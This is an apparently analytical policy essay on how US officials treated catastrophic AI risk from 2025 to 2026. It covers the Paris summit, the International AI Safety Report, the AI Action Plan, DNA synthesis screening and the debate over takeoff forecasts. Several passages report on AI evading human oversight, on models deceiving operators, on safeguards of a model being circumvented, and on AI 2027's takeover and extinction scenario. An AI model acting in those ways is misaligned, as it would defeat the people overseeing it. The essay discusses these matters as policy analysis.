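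The steam engine is an awkward example for Vance because regulation made it safer. Exploding steamboat boilers killed thousands of Americans in the first half of the nineteenth century. In 1852 Congress passed a law that required pressure tests for boilers and licenses for the engineers who ran them. Explosions became less common, and the country kept industrializing rapidly. This shows that a society can regulate a revolutionary technology for safety and still be transformed by it, though it doesn't prove that AI rules would work as well.

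Vance cited European laws as evidence that caution can destroy an industry. He criticized the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online content, and the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. He said the GDPR burdened small firms with endless legal costs and led some companies to block European users. Some American newspapers did block them in 2018. But neither law aims to prevent an AI catastrophe. Vance did not mention the EU's AI Act, whose duties for developers of the most powerful models were due to begin that August, or any other rule about catastrophic risk.

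Nuclear power would have been a better example. American utilities ordered very few reactors after the 1970s, partly because safety rules had made them slow and expensive to build. Coal plants, whose pollution kills far more people for each unit of electricity, supplied much of the power instead. So a rule meant to avert disasters can cause more deaths than it prevents, and something similar could happen if AI regulation delayed new medicines by several years. But decades of records show how dangerous reactors and coal plants are, and there are no such records for AI systems more capable than any that exist.

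Vance's remaining claim was that people are too cautious about new technology, which he supported only with his own impression of conferences. The claim is also hard to apply to AI companies, which were releasing more capable models every few months in early 2025.

The claim that "focus matters" is perhaps the most reasonable part of the speech, since a summit lasts two days and a government can only do so many things well. Energy is a good subject to focus on, because a company cannot approve its own power lines. But AI companies already had strong commercial reasons to pursue AI's opportunities. They have weaker reasons to prevent a rare disaster, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Economists usually see this as a reason for governments to focus more on the danger, since the market will take care of much of the rest.

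### The scientific report written for the summit

Vance could have drawn on a risk assessment that governments had ordered for this meeting. After Bletchley Park, they agreed to support a scientific review of advanced AI, and Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues (2025) published it in January 2025 as the *International AI Safety Report*. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, is a Canadian computer scientist and another pioneer of neural networks.

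Ninety-six experts contributed to the report. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated an advisory panel, which included Saif Khan of the US Commerce Department and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The British government provided much of the staff but left the content to the writers. Bengio is very worried about catastrophe, but the contributors included Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, two prominent critics of exaggerated claims about AI. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the text.

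On biological weapons, the experts found that recent models could give some instructions and troubleshooting advice for reproducing known agents. In one set of experiments, a model's plans for producing such weapons were sometimes better than those of human experts with internet access. One company had raised its own rating of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". But the experts noted that a real attempt would still need substantial resources and skill. They also warned that a full assessment is difficult because much of the relevant research is classified.

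The findings on hacking were also mixed. Models could handle hacking tasks of low and medium complexity. Researchers had built systems that found and exploited some software flaws on their own, and one system, working with humans, had found a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. It was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

Bengio and colleagues reported broad agreement that the AI of the time was not capable enough to pose a risk of loss of control. Some experts thought loss of control implausible within the next several years, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but considered it serious enough to deserve attention. Researchers had seen modest progress toward abilities that such a scenario would probably require, including programming, hacking and evading human oversight.

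Vance could have reassured the audience by citing the agreement that existing models could not escape human control, or by quoting the skeptics on later systems. He ignored the subject, so the audience could not tell whether he had considered the danger and judged it small.

The International AI Safety Report did not recommend any policy, but described an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act before the evidence is strong, their rules may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait and AI improves suddenly, they may be too late to protect people. Of these two risks, Vance focused almost entirely on acting too soon.

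His supporters could fairly object that the assessment was lopsided too. The experts called AI's benefits "vast" but left them out because their subject was risk. A politician who read only this document would learn much about what could go wrong and little about what might be lost through excessive caution. But that is a reason to read it alongside an account of the benefits, as the experts suggested.

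They finished writing in early December 2024. Before publication, Bengio added a note about o3, a model OpenAI had since announced, which beat many human experts on some tests of programming and scientific reasoning. He wrote that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, although nobody yet knew how well o3 would do outside tests. A year later, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), more than 100 experts returned to the evidence dilemma, writing that some emerging risks were already causing documented harm, while others remained uncertain but could be severe.

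### The declaration and the reaction

The United States did not sign the summit's final declaration. More than 60 countries, including China, did, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*. They pledged to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure, and trustworthy". They also promised to narrow digital divides, make AI environmentally sustainable, and protect human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity.

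The refusal to sign the declaration does not establish what the administration thought about catastrophic risk. The declaration listed "safe" as one of seven adjectives and did not require anyone to test a model or hold one back. It also included language on inclusion and gender equality of the kind the administration was removing from policy at home. Britain, which had founded the summit series, also declined to sign, but its government wanted more about serious dangers and complained that the text did not deal properly with national security. Vance did not mention the declaration in his speech.

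Many of the other leaders held positions closer to Vance's than his tone suggested. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said AI "has to be safe" but promised in the same speech to cut red tape. Macron called for global rules and announced large new investments. Altman, who ran one of the biggest AI companies, told Sky News that Europe did not need more regulation. The bluntest warning quoted in the Los Angeles Times came from Pierre Vandier, a French admiral in charge of modernizing NATO's forces, who said people would one day have to find ways to control AI "or else we will lose control of everything".

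Vance's supporters liked the change of subject most. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a response from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, contrasted the speech with earlier summits, which it described as pessimistic and foreboding. It called Biden's approach "fear-based", but the phrases it quoted as evidence were about systems being ineffective, biased or a threat to people's rights. These are everyday harms, and someone could reject all of those complaints and still worry about an AI-enabled pandemic.

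R Street also read the speech as an invitation. Vance had called for partnership in a "spirit of openness and collaboration" and asked Europeans to approach AI with optimism. On this reading, he wanted other countries to join the United States on better terms, and saw the alternative as a world that ran on technology from authoritarian states. This interpretation fits much of the text, but Vance also said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening rules on its technology companies, which limited what a partner could do.

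The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, also welcomed the speech. Writing for the Chamber, Richards (2025) called it a "much-needed paradigm shift" and asked for risk-based rules that rely mainly on existing law. He was encouraged by Britain's decision, days after the summit, to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. But the renamed institute still took safety seriously. It gave up work on bias and free speech and narrowed its focus to the gravest dangers, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.

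Platformer described the administration's policy as little more than "let's see what happens" and called it dangerously negligent. Its columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which had an obvious stake in the argument. "Negligent" seems fair for a speech that left out the worst outcomes experts had warned about, but the speech did not set out the whole policy. Vance had promised an action plan, which his advisers had only begun to write.

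### Vance on *AI 2027* and a possible pause

Three months later, Vance sounded much less sure of himself. In May 2025, while in Rome for the inauguration of Pope Leo XIV, he gave a long interview to the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, published as *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025). Near the end, Douthat asked him how much he worried about AI.

Vance was still optimistic about jobs. He said people had predicted that cash machines would put bank tellers out of work, yet there are more tellers now than when the machines arrived. The number of American tellers grew for decades, but it has fallen sharply since about 2010 as customers switched to banking on their phones. Douthat pointed out that Vance was assuming a fairly slow pace of change, and Vance agreed. Vance also expressed hope, rather than certainty, that AI would not put three million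 truck drivers out of work.

Vance was most worried about the effects outside the economy. He said AI could be "profoundly dark and negative" for teenagers, who might come to prefer the constant gratification of chatbots to people with needs of their own. He also said that people could wake up "very soon" in a world with no cybersecurity and no safe bank accounts, and that AI might disrupt communications through attacks in space. He had mentioned none of these risks in Paris, though the security failures could amount to a catastrophe if hospitals and power grids failed along with the banks.

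"I'm worried about this stuff", Vance said, and he said he had read the paper by an earlier guest, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's interview, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), came out six days before Vance's. The paper, *AI 2027*, is a forecast that Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote as a story. In it, AI systems take over AI research, progress accelerates sharply, and the United States and China race each other instead of slowing down. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the story ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

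Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be "getting out of control in some way". Vance said he didn't know, and that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese AI. He hoped that Pope Leo would provide guidance, because the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on such a large change.

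The interview considerably qualifies the speech, because Vance treated loss of control as a situation a government might one day face rather than as a fantasy. He also gave a serious reason for hesitating. If both governments would rather pause together than race, but each thinks pausing alone would be the worst outcome, neither will stop on trust, though both might stop if each could check what the other was doing. Much therefore depends on whether they can check, which Kokotajlo's team has since tried to answer in a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In that scenario, the two countries make a verified agreement to ban runaway acceleration, and Rodriguez and Cox report that superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of careful work. Such a deal might fail, but it addresses the problem Vance raised.

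But the interview did not change any policy. Churches can offer moral guidance but have no authority to inspect data centers, and Vance did not propose tests, talks with China or a plan for the scenario Douthat had described.

Vance's later comments have also been mostly about morality and culture. Gizmodo reported that when the pope issued an encyclical on AI in 2026, Vance told NBC News that what he had read of it sounded "very profound". That September he told a Christian podcaster that there was some "really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around certain uses of AI, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). These remarks show that he is uneasy about AI, particularly about people treating it as a person, but they give little indication of whether he expects a catastrophe.

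### Kratsios at the United Nations

While Vance was voicing doubts in public, Kratsios hardened the Paris position. On 24 September 2025, he said at a UN Security Council debate on AI in New York, which South Korea had convened, that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025).

In the same remarks, Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation" and grouped it with social equity and climate "catastrophism", according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Existential risk usually means the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse, the worst part of catastrophic AI risk. His remark was much more direct than anything Vance had said in Paris, but it was about the people who worry rather than the size of the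 danger. He had little time to discuss the danger itself, since he spoke for less than five minutes, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a favorable account. CSIS noted that other governments repeatedly raised the same risk in the debate.

Kratsios had a better argument about power. A Washington Examiner opinion piece praised him for linking global governance of AI to mass control and the loss of freedom. An agency strong enough to stop any dangerous AI project could also stop projects its members disliked for political reasons, and some of those members would be dictatorships. People who fear catastrophe should take this seriously, because permanent rule by a small group is one of the outcomes they fear.

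But the UN was not close to creating such an agency. Its new Global Dialogue on AI Governance was a forum for governments to talk, and its new scientific panel was meant to advise them. Neither could order a company to do anything. Some countries wanted to go further, and *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) described the meetings as part of an effort to consider possible curbs. Even so, a government can refuse to be ruled by an international body and still exchange test results and warnings with other countries. Axios noted that if the United States stayed away, it might not be part of any global agreement on how to respond after an AI disaster.

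The administration still supported some international work on dangerous technology. One day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty against biological weapons, using AI to verify compliance. In an official statement to the UN's disarmament committee that autumn, the U.S. government called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive". It went on to say that state-backed hackers were endangering lives by attacking hospitals, power and communications. Officials were willing to discuss mass harm at the UN when the source was a hostile state or a pathogen, but objected when the subject was controlling AI itself.

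Kratsios repeated the position on 20 February 2026 in New Delhi, at the next summit in the series that Britain had begun. "We totally reject global governance of AI", he said, according to an AFP report in the Daily Tribune (2026). He argued that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control". That morning António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had said that the new scientific panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality".

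Kratsios complained, probably in the same New Delhi speech, of international efforts that "maintain a general atmosphere of fear", a line Platformer later quoted. Whether such an atmosphere is a problem depends on whether there is something to be afraid of. Fear can lead to bad policy, and a meeting where everyone is frightened may overlook what AI could do for poor countries. But by early May, the White House was opposing Anthropic's plan to let about 70 more companies use its new model, Mythos, because the model was so good at hacking.

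## What the AI Action Plan says about catastrophic risk

In Paris, Vance accepted that some concerns about AI safety should remain but did not name them. The AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, is the closest the administration came that year to naming them officially.

The plan is 23 pages long and contains 103 recommendations, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), which audited what became of them. Nearly all of them call for action by federal agencies, and CSET cautioned that the key measures were only proposals. Still, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio put their names to the text, after the government had collected more than 10,000 public comments. The plan is therefore better evidence of what the administration was willing to state formally than a podcast is.

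The White House set out three principles for the whole plan in its introduction. One concerns American workers and another concerns ideological bias. The third is that the government must stop malicious actors from misusing or stealing AI and must "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks". Vance had promised in Paris to prevent theft and misuse, but not to monitor for unforeseen risks.

### Hacking and weapons

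The AI Action Plan addresses catastrophic risk most plainly on page 22, where it says that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near ...". Its examples are hacking and help with making chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

The AI Action Plan says that the most powerful AI systems "may" pose new national security risks in the "near future", including in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. "May" is a weak claim, since the sentence would be true even if the chance were 1 percent. "Near future" is stronger, because it rules out the common reply that dangerous AI is a problem for a later generation. The list of weapons covers both a homemade bomb that kills ten people and an engineered disease that kills millions, and the plan does not specify which its signatories meant. But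 several of the weapons could cause mass death, so the signatories accepted at least the possibility of catastrophic misuse.

None of the plan's 30 footnotes supports its warning about weapons and hacking. They point to executive orders, laws, speeches and agency documents. Evidence was available, since the *International AI Safety Report* had described relevant experiments six months earlier. But the signatories gave no sources for the benefits of AI either, even when they forecast an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once". The lack of evidence is probably due to the kind of document they were writing, rather than any special carelessness about danger.

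The signatories recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier models "in partnership with frontier AI developers", with help from agencies that understand weapons and hacking, and that the government recruit leading AI researchers to do the work. Because the United States leads in AI, they wrote, the risks in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. On this reasoning, even someone who fully trusts American companies should want the tests. But it makes the danger sound mainly foreign, when a terrorist could use a model that an American company already sells.

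### Engineered pathogens

On its last page, the plan says AI will unlock "nearly limitless potential" in biology but "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". "Could" is as weak as "may", and the plan again cites no source. But the next sentence begins "The solution to this problem", so the signatories evidently thought the danger was real enough to need a solution.

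The plan's solution is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A biologist who needs a particular gene usually sends the sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. To screen an order, the company compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. Screening is a good place to intervene because a chatbot's advice about a virus is harmless until someone obtains the physical material, and the check works the same way whichever chatbot gave the advice.

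The AI Action Plan recommends requiring every institution that receives federal research money to buy only from DNA suppliers that screen their orders. It also recommends that the government "create enforcement mechanisms for this requirement rather than relying on voluntary attestation". This is the plan's toughest language about any danger, and it applies to laboratories and DNA companies rather than AI developers. The plan also asks OSTP to help suppliers share information about suspicious customers, so that someone turned away by one company can't simply try another.

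### Poorly understood models

The AI Action Plan's strongest wording about AI itself is in a section on research. It says without qualification, "Today, the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood." The plan adds that technologists often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes its behavior hard to predict.

People who fear losing control of AI start from the same premise. If developers cannot see why a model does what it does, they cannot check whether it has picked up an unintended goal.

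The AI Action Plan presents the unpredictability of advanced AI as an obstacle to military use rather than as a danger in itself. It says unpredictability can make advanced AI hard to use for defense and in other work "where lives are at stake", and that research breakthroughs would let the country use AI systems "to their fullest potential in high-stakes national security domains".

Unpredictable military AI and loss of control call for different solutions. A commander who doubts a targeting system can leave it switched off, and then the army loses a useful tool but nobody dies. Loss of control concerns systems that companies are already running, including in their own laboratories, where no commander decides whether to use them. An army mainly wants a system that works reliably in expected conditions, but a system that does so could still behave differently if it had a chance to escape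 oversight.

The AI Action Plan says the United States "must aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces", and it does not ask the military to wait for the research either. Once the Defense Department has successfully automated a task, it should try to hand the task over to AI permanently "as quickly as practicable". The plan says military AI must be secure and reliable, but not how anyone would establish this for a system whose workings are poorly understood.

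The plan still recommends much of the research that people worried about loss of control have asked for. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, would lead a program on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and robustness (withstanding deliberate attempts to make a model fail). The plan does not define "AI control systems". Congressional staff took the term to mean "ensuring AI systems remain in human control" in the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing with Kratsios. A method that shows why a model chose a target might also show that it was deceiving its operators. Someone who feared loss of control might have written the section this way to persuade skeptical colleagues to fund the work, but there is no evidence that anyone did.

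### What the plan leaves out

The Action Plan covers two of the three dangerous abilities listed in Biden's order, weapons-making and hacking, but leaves out the third, evading human control. Its closest recommendation is to check foreign AI systems for "backdoors and other malicious behavior". A backdoor is a hidden weakness that someone adds on purpose, so checking for one guards against a hostile government rather than a model with aims of its own. Another section calls for agencies to prepare for AI failures that disrupt critical services, but it reads like ordinary planning for a computer outage.

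The AI Action Plan does not estimate the probability of any harm, even roughly. Government documents seldom do, but US intelligence agencies routinely use words such as "unlikely" to mean agreed ranges of percentages, and the plan could have done the same. Without some idea of how likely an attack is, nobody can judge whether screening DNA and testing models is a proportionate response or far too little.

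The AI Action Plan recommends no binding safety duty for AI developers. A company could decline to test whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, or test it and keep the result secret. The plan encourages companies to publish models whose weights anyone can download, but leaves the decision "fundamentally up to the developer". Nobody can recall such a model once it is released, and users can remove its safeguards. If the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, nothing in the plan would let the government prevent its release.

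The AI Action Plan recommends that the government buy language models only from companies whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". That condition could also have included a test for weapons-related abilities, which would have affected only companies that wanted federal contracts. On the day the plan came out, Trump signed three orders, on ideological bias in the models that agencies buy, permits for data centers, and AI exports. None of them put the plan's recommendations on weapons, pathogens or control into effect.

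### Onerous rules and money for the states

The plan's first section, long before any mention of weapons, is called "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". It praises Trump for revoking Biden's order, which it says "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". In January the White House had called the order itself onerous. The plan's wording is easier to defend, because it predicts later rules rather than describing what companies had to do.

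The AI Action Plan also says that federal money for AI should not go to states "with burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds", but that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". It defines neither "burdensome" nor "prudent", so a state that required developers to test whether their models could help with biological weapons could not have told from the plan whether it would lose federal money.

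Close readers disagreed about how much this passage would matter. Bullock (2025), a legal scholar at the Institute for Law & AI, welcomed it in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* as a retreat from a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate had rejected 99 to 1 a few weeks earlier. He could find hardly any federal AI money going to states, so the threat to withhold it seemed small. He also doubted that the Federal Communications Commission, which the plan asked to look for conflicts with state laws, had the power to override many of them.

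Vivek Chilukuri was more suspicious. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a Washington security think tank's commentary on the plan, he wrote that the administration was using federal money to get an effect similar to the ban's. How much it deterred states would depend on what officials counted as "AI-related". Chilukuri turned out to be closer to the truth, because in December Trump's order against state laws put part of a broadband fund at risk, and few people would consider broadband an AI program.

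The AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change and diversity programs from the government's voluntary guide to managing AI risk, though CSET noted that the guide does not specifically mention misinformation. This part of the plan did not obviously target safety, since it did not recommend cutting anything in the guide about safety.

### Did the signatories contradict themselves?

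The plan seems to contradict public statements by Sacks and Kratsios, who both signed it. It warns that AI might soon help people make biological weapons. But Sacks later mocked a "doomer industrial complex" online, and Kratsios told the United Nations, two months after the plan came out, that existential risk was an "ideological fixation". They should not have signed the plan if they believed that AI could not cause a catastrophe.

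An attack that killed a million people would be catastrophic without being existential, so Kratsios could consistently fear such an attack and dismiss talk of extinction. In the press release for the plan, the White House (2025) quoted Sacks as saying that the country must "avoid Orwellian uses of AI", so he did think the technology could be dangerous in the wrong hands. The officials' speeches and the plan conflict mostly in tone. Little in the speeches suggested that these officials wanted government scientists to check whether chatbots could help make nerve agents.

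The AI Action Plan acknowledges misuse risk but leaves out loss of control. Its signatories never wrote that loss of control was impossible or unlikely, and they recommended research that would help prevent it. Saying that the administration accepted misuse risk but rejected loss of control and regulation is therefore an overstatement, though it is more accurate than saying that the administration dismissed catastrophic risk altogether. It is unclear from the text whether the signatories left out loss of control because they did not believe in it, because they disagreed with each other, or because the subject divided Trump's supporters.

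The AI Action Plan opposes regulating AI developers, but it does not reject all regulation. For DNA suppliers, it proposes a mandatory rule with enforcement rather than voluntary promises.

There is a reasonable argument for treating AI developers and DNA suppliers differently. A rule for American developers would not bind a Chinese laboratory that puts its model online, while screening DNA orders covers users of every model. Screening also lets the many biologists who mean no harm keep using the models for help.

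The argument is weaker for hacking, because attackers don't have to go through a supplier to reach their target. The AI Action Plan relies on defense instead, saying that operators of critical infrastructure "can stay ahead of emerging threats" by adopting AI tools. This seems optimistic, since the plan had just noted that many of those operators have limited money. The argument fails completely for loss of control. Only the developer can take precautions before the system runs, and a policy that relies on later safeguards offers no protection if the system itself is the problem.

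### The reception

Safety groups had expected a much worse plan. In *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, the newsletter Transformer reported that almost everyone it had spoken to was pleasantly surprised. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the plan "cautiously promising", and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was "pretty happy" with much of it. They liked the research on interpretability and control, the continued role for CAISI and the screening of DNA orders, which few of them had expected.

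Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, thought parts of the plan were a step in the right direction. But he called the plan a "missed opportunity" to discuss loss of control and "at best a start". Transformer added that better testing methods are only useful if companies test their models, which they were not required to do.

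Bullock told Transformer that people liked the plan because it reflected an awareness that safety and innovation "aren't conflicting values". That description fits the sections on research and testing well, but it is generous to a document that opens with an attack on regulation. Bullock also counted among the highlights preparation for AI emergencies and better security at AI companies, whose models he thought China could steal. None of these measures requires much from developers, which may be why an administration hostile to regulation could accept them.

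Anthropic, which Sacks would soon accuse of fearmongering, called the plan's emphasis on misuse and future risks "appropriate and excellent" and praised the research on interpretability and control. Its main complaint was that developers had no duty to publish their safety tests or show how they managed catastrophic risks. Like the administration, it disliked a patchwork of state laws, but it opposed stopping states from acting if Congress did not.

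Anthropic cited the protections against weapons misuse that it had voluntarily added to its Claude Opus 4 model as evidence that safety need not slow innovation. The example is decent evidence that a well-funded company can afford such protections, but weaker evidence that a legal requirement would not slow innovation, since the requirement would also cover companies with less money and less interest in the problem.

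Some of the praise came from groups whose own suggestions appeared in the plan. Anthropic noted that many of the recommendations matched what it had sent OSTP in March, and CSET gave the same explanation for the friendly response overall. Low expectations also helped. The same groups might well have called these passages thin if a Democratic administration had published them after a year of safety legislation.

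### What agencies had done by late 2026

The Wilson Center judged that by 27 August 2026 the government had completed seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54. Work was in progress on nine, and the center could not verify the other 33 from public records. These figures measure announcements more than results, because an agency could complete a recommendation by issuing guidance or opening a program. Some work on weapons may also be secret, so public records would not show it.

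Of the plan's recommendations on catastrophic risk, the testing of frontier models advanced furthest, and CAISI published several evaluations of Chinese systems. The plan had also warned about hacking, and Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, wrote that major leaps in AI's hacking and autonomous abilities had made its emphasis on national security seem prescient. But they found that the White House had departed from the plan when responding to security problems, which left the market uncertain. In June 2026, after Anthropic's partners reported ways around the safeguards on its Mythos model, the administration used an export control to temporarily restrict foreigners' access to the model. The plan had recommended testing models for dangerous abilities but had not recommended a procedure for responding when tests found them.

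The research on control is harder to trace. The Wilson Center's account of the year does not mention DARPA's program on interpretability and control. The House committee's briefing of January 2026 only restates the plan's recommendation, although it lists new grants for other parts of the plan, such as $75 million from the National Science Foundation toward open AI models for science. These omissions do not prove that DARPA did nothing, but Transformer had warned in July 2025 that the promise might turn out to be "little more than lip service", and a year later it was still hard to show that it had been more than that.

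The work on pathogens has the clearest record, and it was very slow. The Biden administration had already written a screening policy in 2024, which relied on nucleic acid suppliers to attest that they screened their orders. From April 2025, federally funded life scientists would probably have to check that their supplier complied, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Trump ordered a stricter replacement in May 2025, so the plan largely repeated his instruction. The deadline passed that August, about two weeks after the plan's release, and a year later the Wilson Center could find neither a replacement nor the promised system for sharing information about suspicious customers.

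The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It takes full effect in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Scientists with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of a DNA sequence, using screening tools that a federal standards agency has verified. They must also confirm who their customers are and report suspicious orders. New machines that print DNA in a laboratory must block any job that the screening has not cleared. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

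This system enforces screening, as the plan had asked, but it has large gaps. Privately funded laboratories and individuals are exempt, so the rules would probably not cover a terrorist. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, cites the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, who pointed out that someone might order fragments too short for screening from several companies and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried about the DNA printers already in use, which the policy does not cover, and about ways of altering a pathogen that do not require made-to-order DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford thought the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, but doubted that the standards agency would get enough money for the work.

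Only Congress can extend the rule to every customer. Bills in both houses would move in that direction, and many suppliers want Congress to act. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) listed industry support for written requirements among the reasons the idea had become more popular in both parties, though she warned that companies might shape the rules to serve their own interests. NTI noted that, according to the White House's own policy, responsible suppliers have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards. An AI company that spends months testing a model before release likewise has to compete with rivals that don't, but the Action Plan left that testing voluntary.

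## The claim that predictions of rapid takeoff had failed

On 9 August 2025, seventeen days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, which warned that AI might soon help people make weapons, Sacks wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". His post was about 600 words long and was the most detailed claim about the risk itself that any White House adviser made that year. His later posts on Anthropic and on donors dealt mainly with other people's motives, but this one gave reasons that readers can check against the forecasts he was criticizing and against what AI has done since.

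OpenAI had released GPT-5 two days earlier, and the launch had gone badly. According to Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, the software that routes questions to different versions of the model broke, and users disliked the usage limits and the model's new personality. The name had also led people to expect more, but GPT-5 was a refinement of OpenAI's recent models rather than a much bigger one. Within a week, the popular view was that AI was fast approaching its limits.

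### What Sacks argued

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, reprinted the whole post on his blog, in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*. Sacks relied on five premises:

1. The doomers predicted a rapid takeoff to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence".
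2. Instead, the leading models have clustered around similar test scores, and companies keep overtaking one another. Sacks thought this "shouldn't be possible" if one of them had achieved a rapid takeoff.
3. Models are specializing in areas such as coding, math and personality, and no single model is becoming all-knowing.
4. People still have to give models context, prompt them heavily and verify the output, again and again.
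5. Models are "still at zero" in setting their own objective function, the measure of success that a system works toward.

Sacks concluded that "Oppenheimer has left the building" and that the current situation was "Goldilocks". He said five major American companies were competing hard, and he expected models that anyone can download to play a large part. He drew on the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power between many combinations of people and AI instead of one dominant system. Lichtenberg (2025) could not tell which five companies Sacks meant, and listed eight doing advanced work in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*.

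Sacks thought the most likely dystopia was one in which corporations and the state combined their power and used AI for censorship and control. He argued that competition made this harder. Some of the doomers shared his concern.

He also praised the "strong improvement" in models, so he was not claiming that progress had stopped. He wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", and near the end he repeated that there was no guarantee the current situation would continue. These caveats fit badly with his opening, because if the situation could change, the predictions could still come true and it was too early to call them wrong.

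Cowen endorsed the post in his title and described the replies to it as "rather unconvincing", but his claim was narrower. He was pleased with GPT-5 and thought it counted against the more extreme scenarios for AI, both utopian and destructive. Krishnan, Sacks's colleague at the White House, went much further in the weeks after the launch, writing that the notion of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". One product from one company could be evidence against that notion, but it could hardly disprove it, whatever "imminent" meant.

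### What the forecasters had predicted

Some people who warned about AI had predicted what Sacks described. In debates with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, Yudkowsky argued that a single project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world once its AI could improve itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a takeoff lasting hours or days would probably leave one project with a decisive advantage. Neither gave a date by which this should happen, so neither had missed a deadline by August 2025. A critic could fairly complain that a forecast with no date is hard to test.

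Sacks accurately described one school of thought but treated it as the whole field. Others who were just as worried did not expect a single leader. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback, argued in 2018 that AI would probably transform the economy over several years, with many developers improving their systems at the same time. The following year he described how people might gradually lose control to AI systems spread throughout the economy.

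*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April, was the best-known forecast in the summer of 2025, and Vance had read it by May. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain and gives dates for its predictions. If Sacks had a particular takeoff forecast in mind, this was an obvious candidate.

The scenario set almost none of its events before August 2025. In its mid-2025 chapter, AI agents are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, and people share stories about tasks the agents bungle. OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind in late 2025. Early in 2026, several competing models match or beat the one OpenBrain had released, including one that anyone can download. OpenBrain then releases a better model. The best Chinese company is about six months behind in mid-2026, and late that year OpenBrain's competitors again seem to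 be catching up.

The big change in *AI 2027* comes in March 2027, when OpenBrain's new model becomes a better programmer than any human and the company runs 200,000 copies of it. The pace of OpenBrain's overall progress only doubles at first, because experiments still take time to run and the model is weaker at deciding what to research. Superintelligence arrives later that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore expected companies to keep overtaking one another for nearly two years before a takeoff. Sacks cited this pattern of companies overtaking one another as proof that no takeoff was coming.

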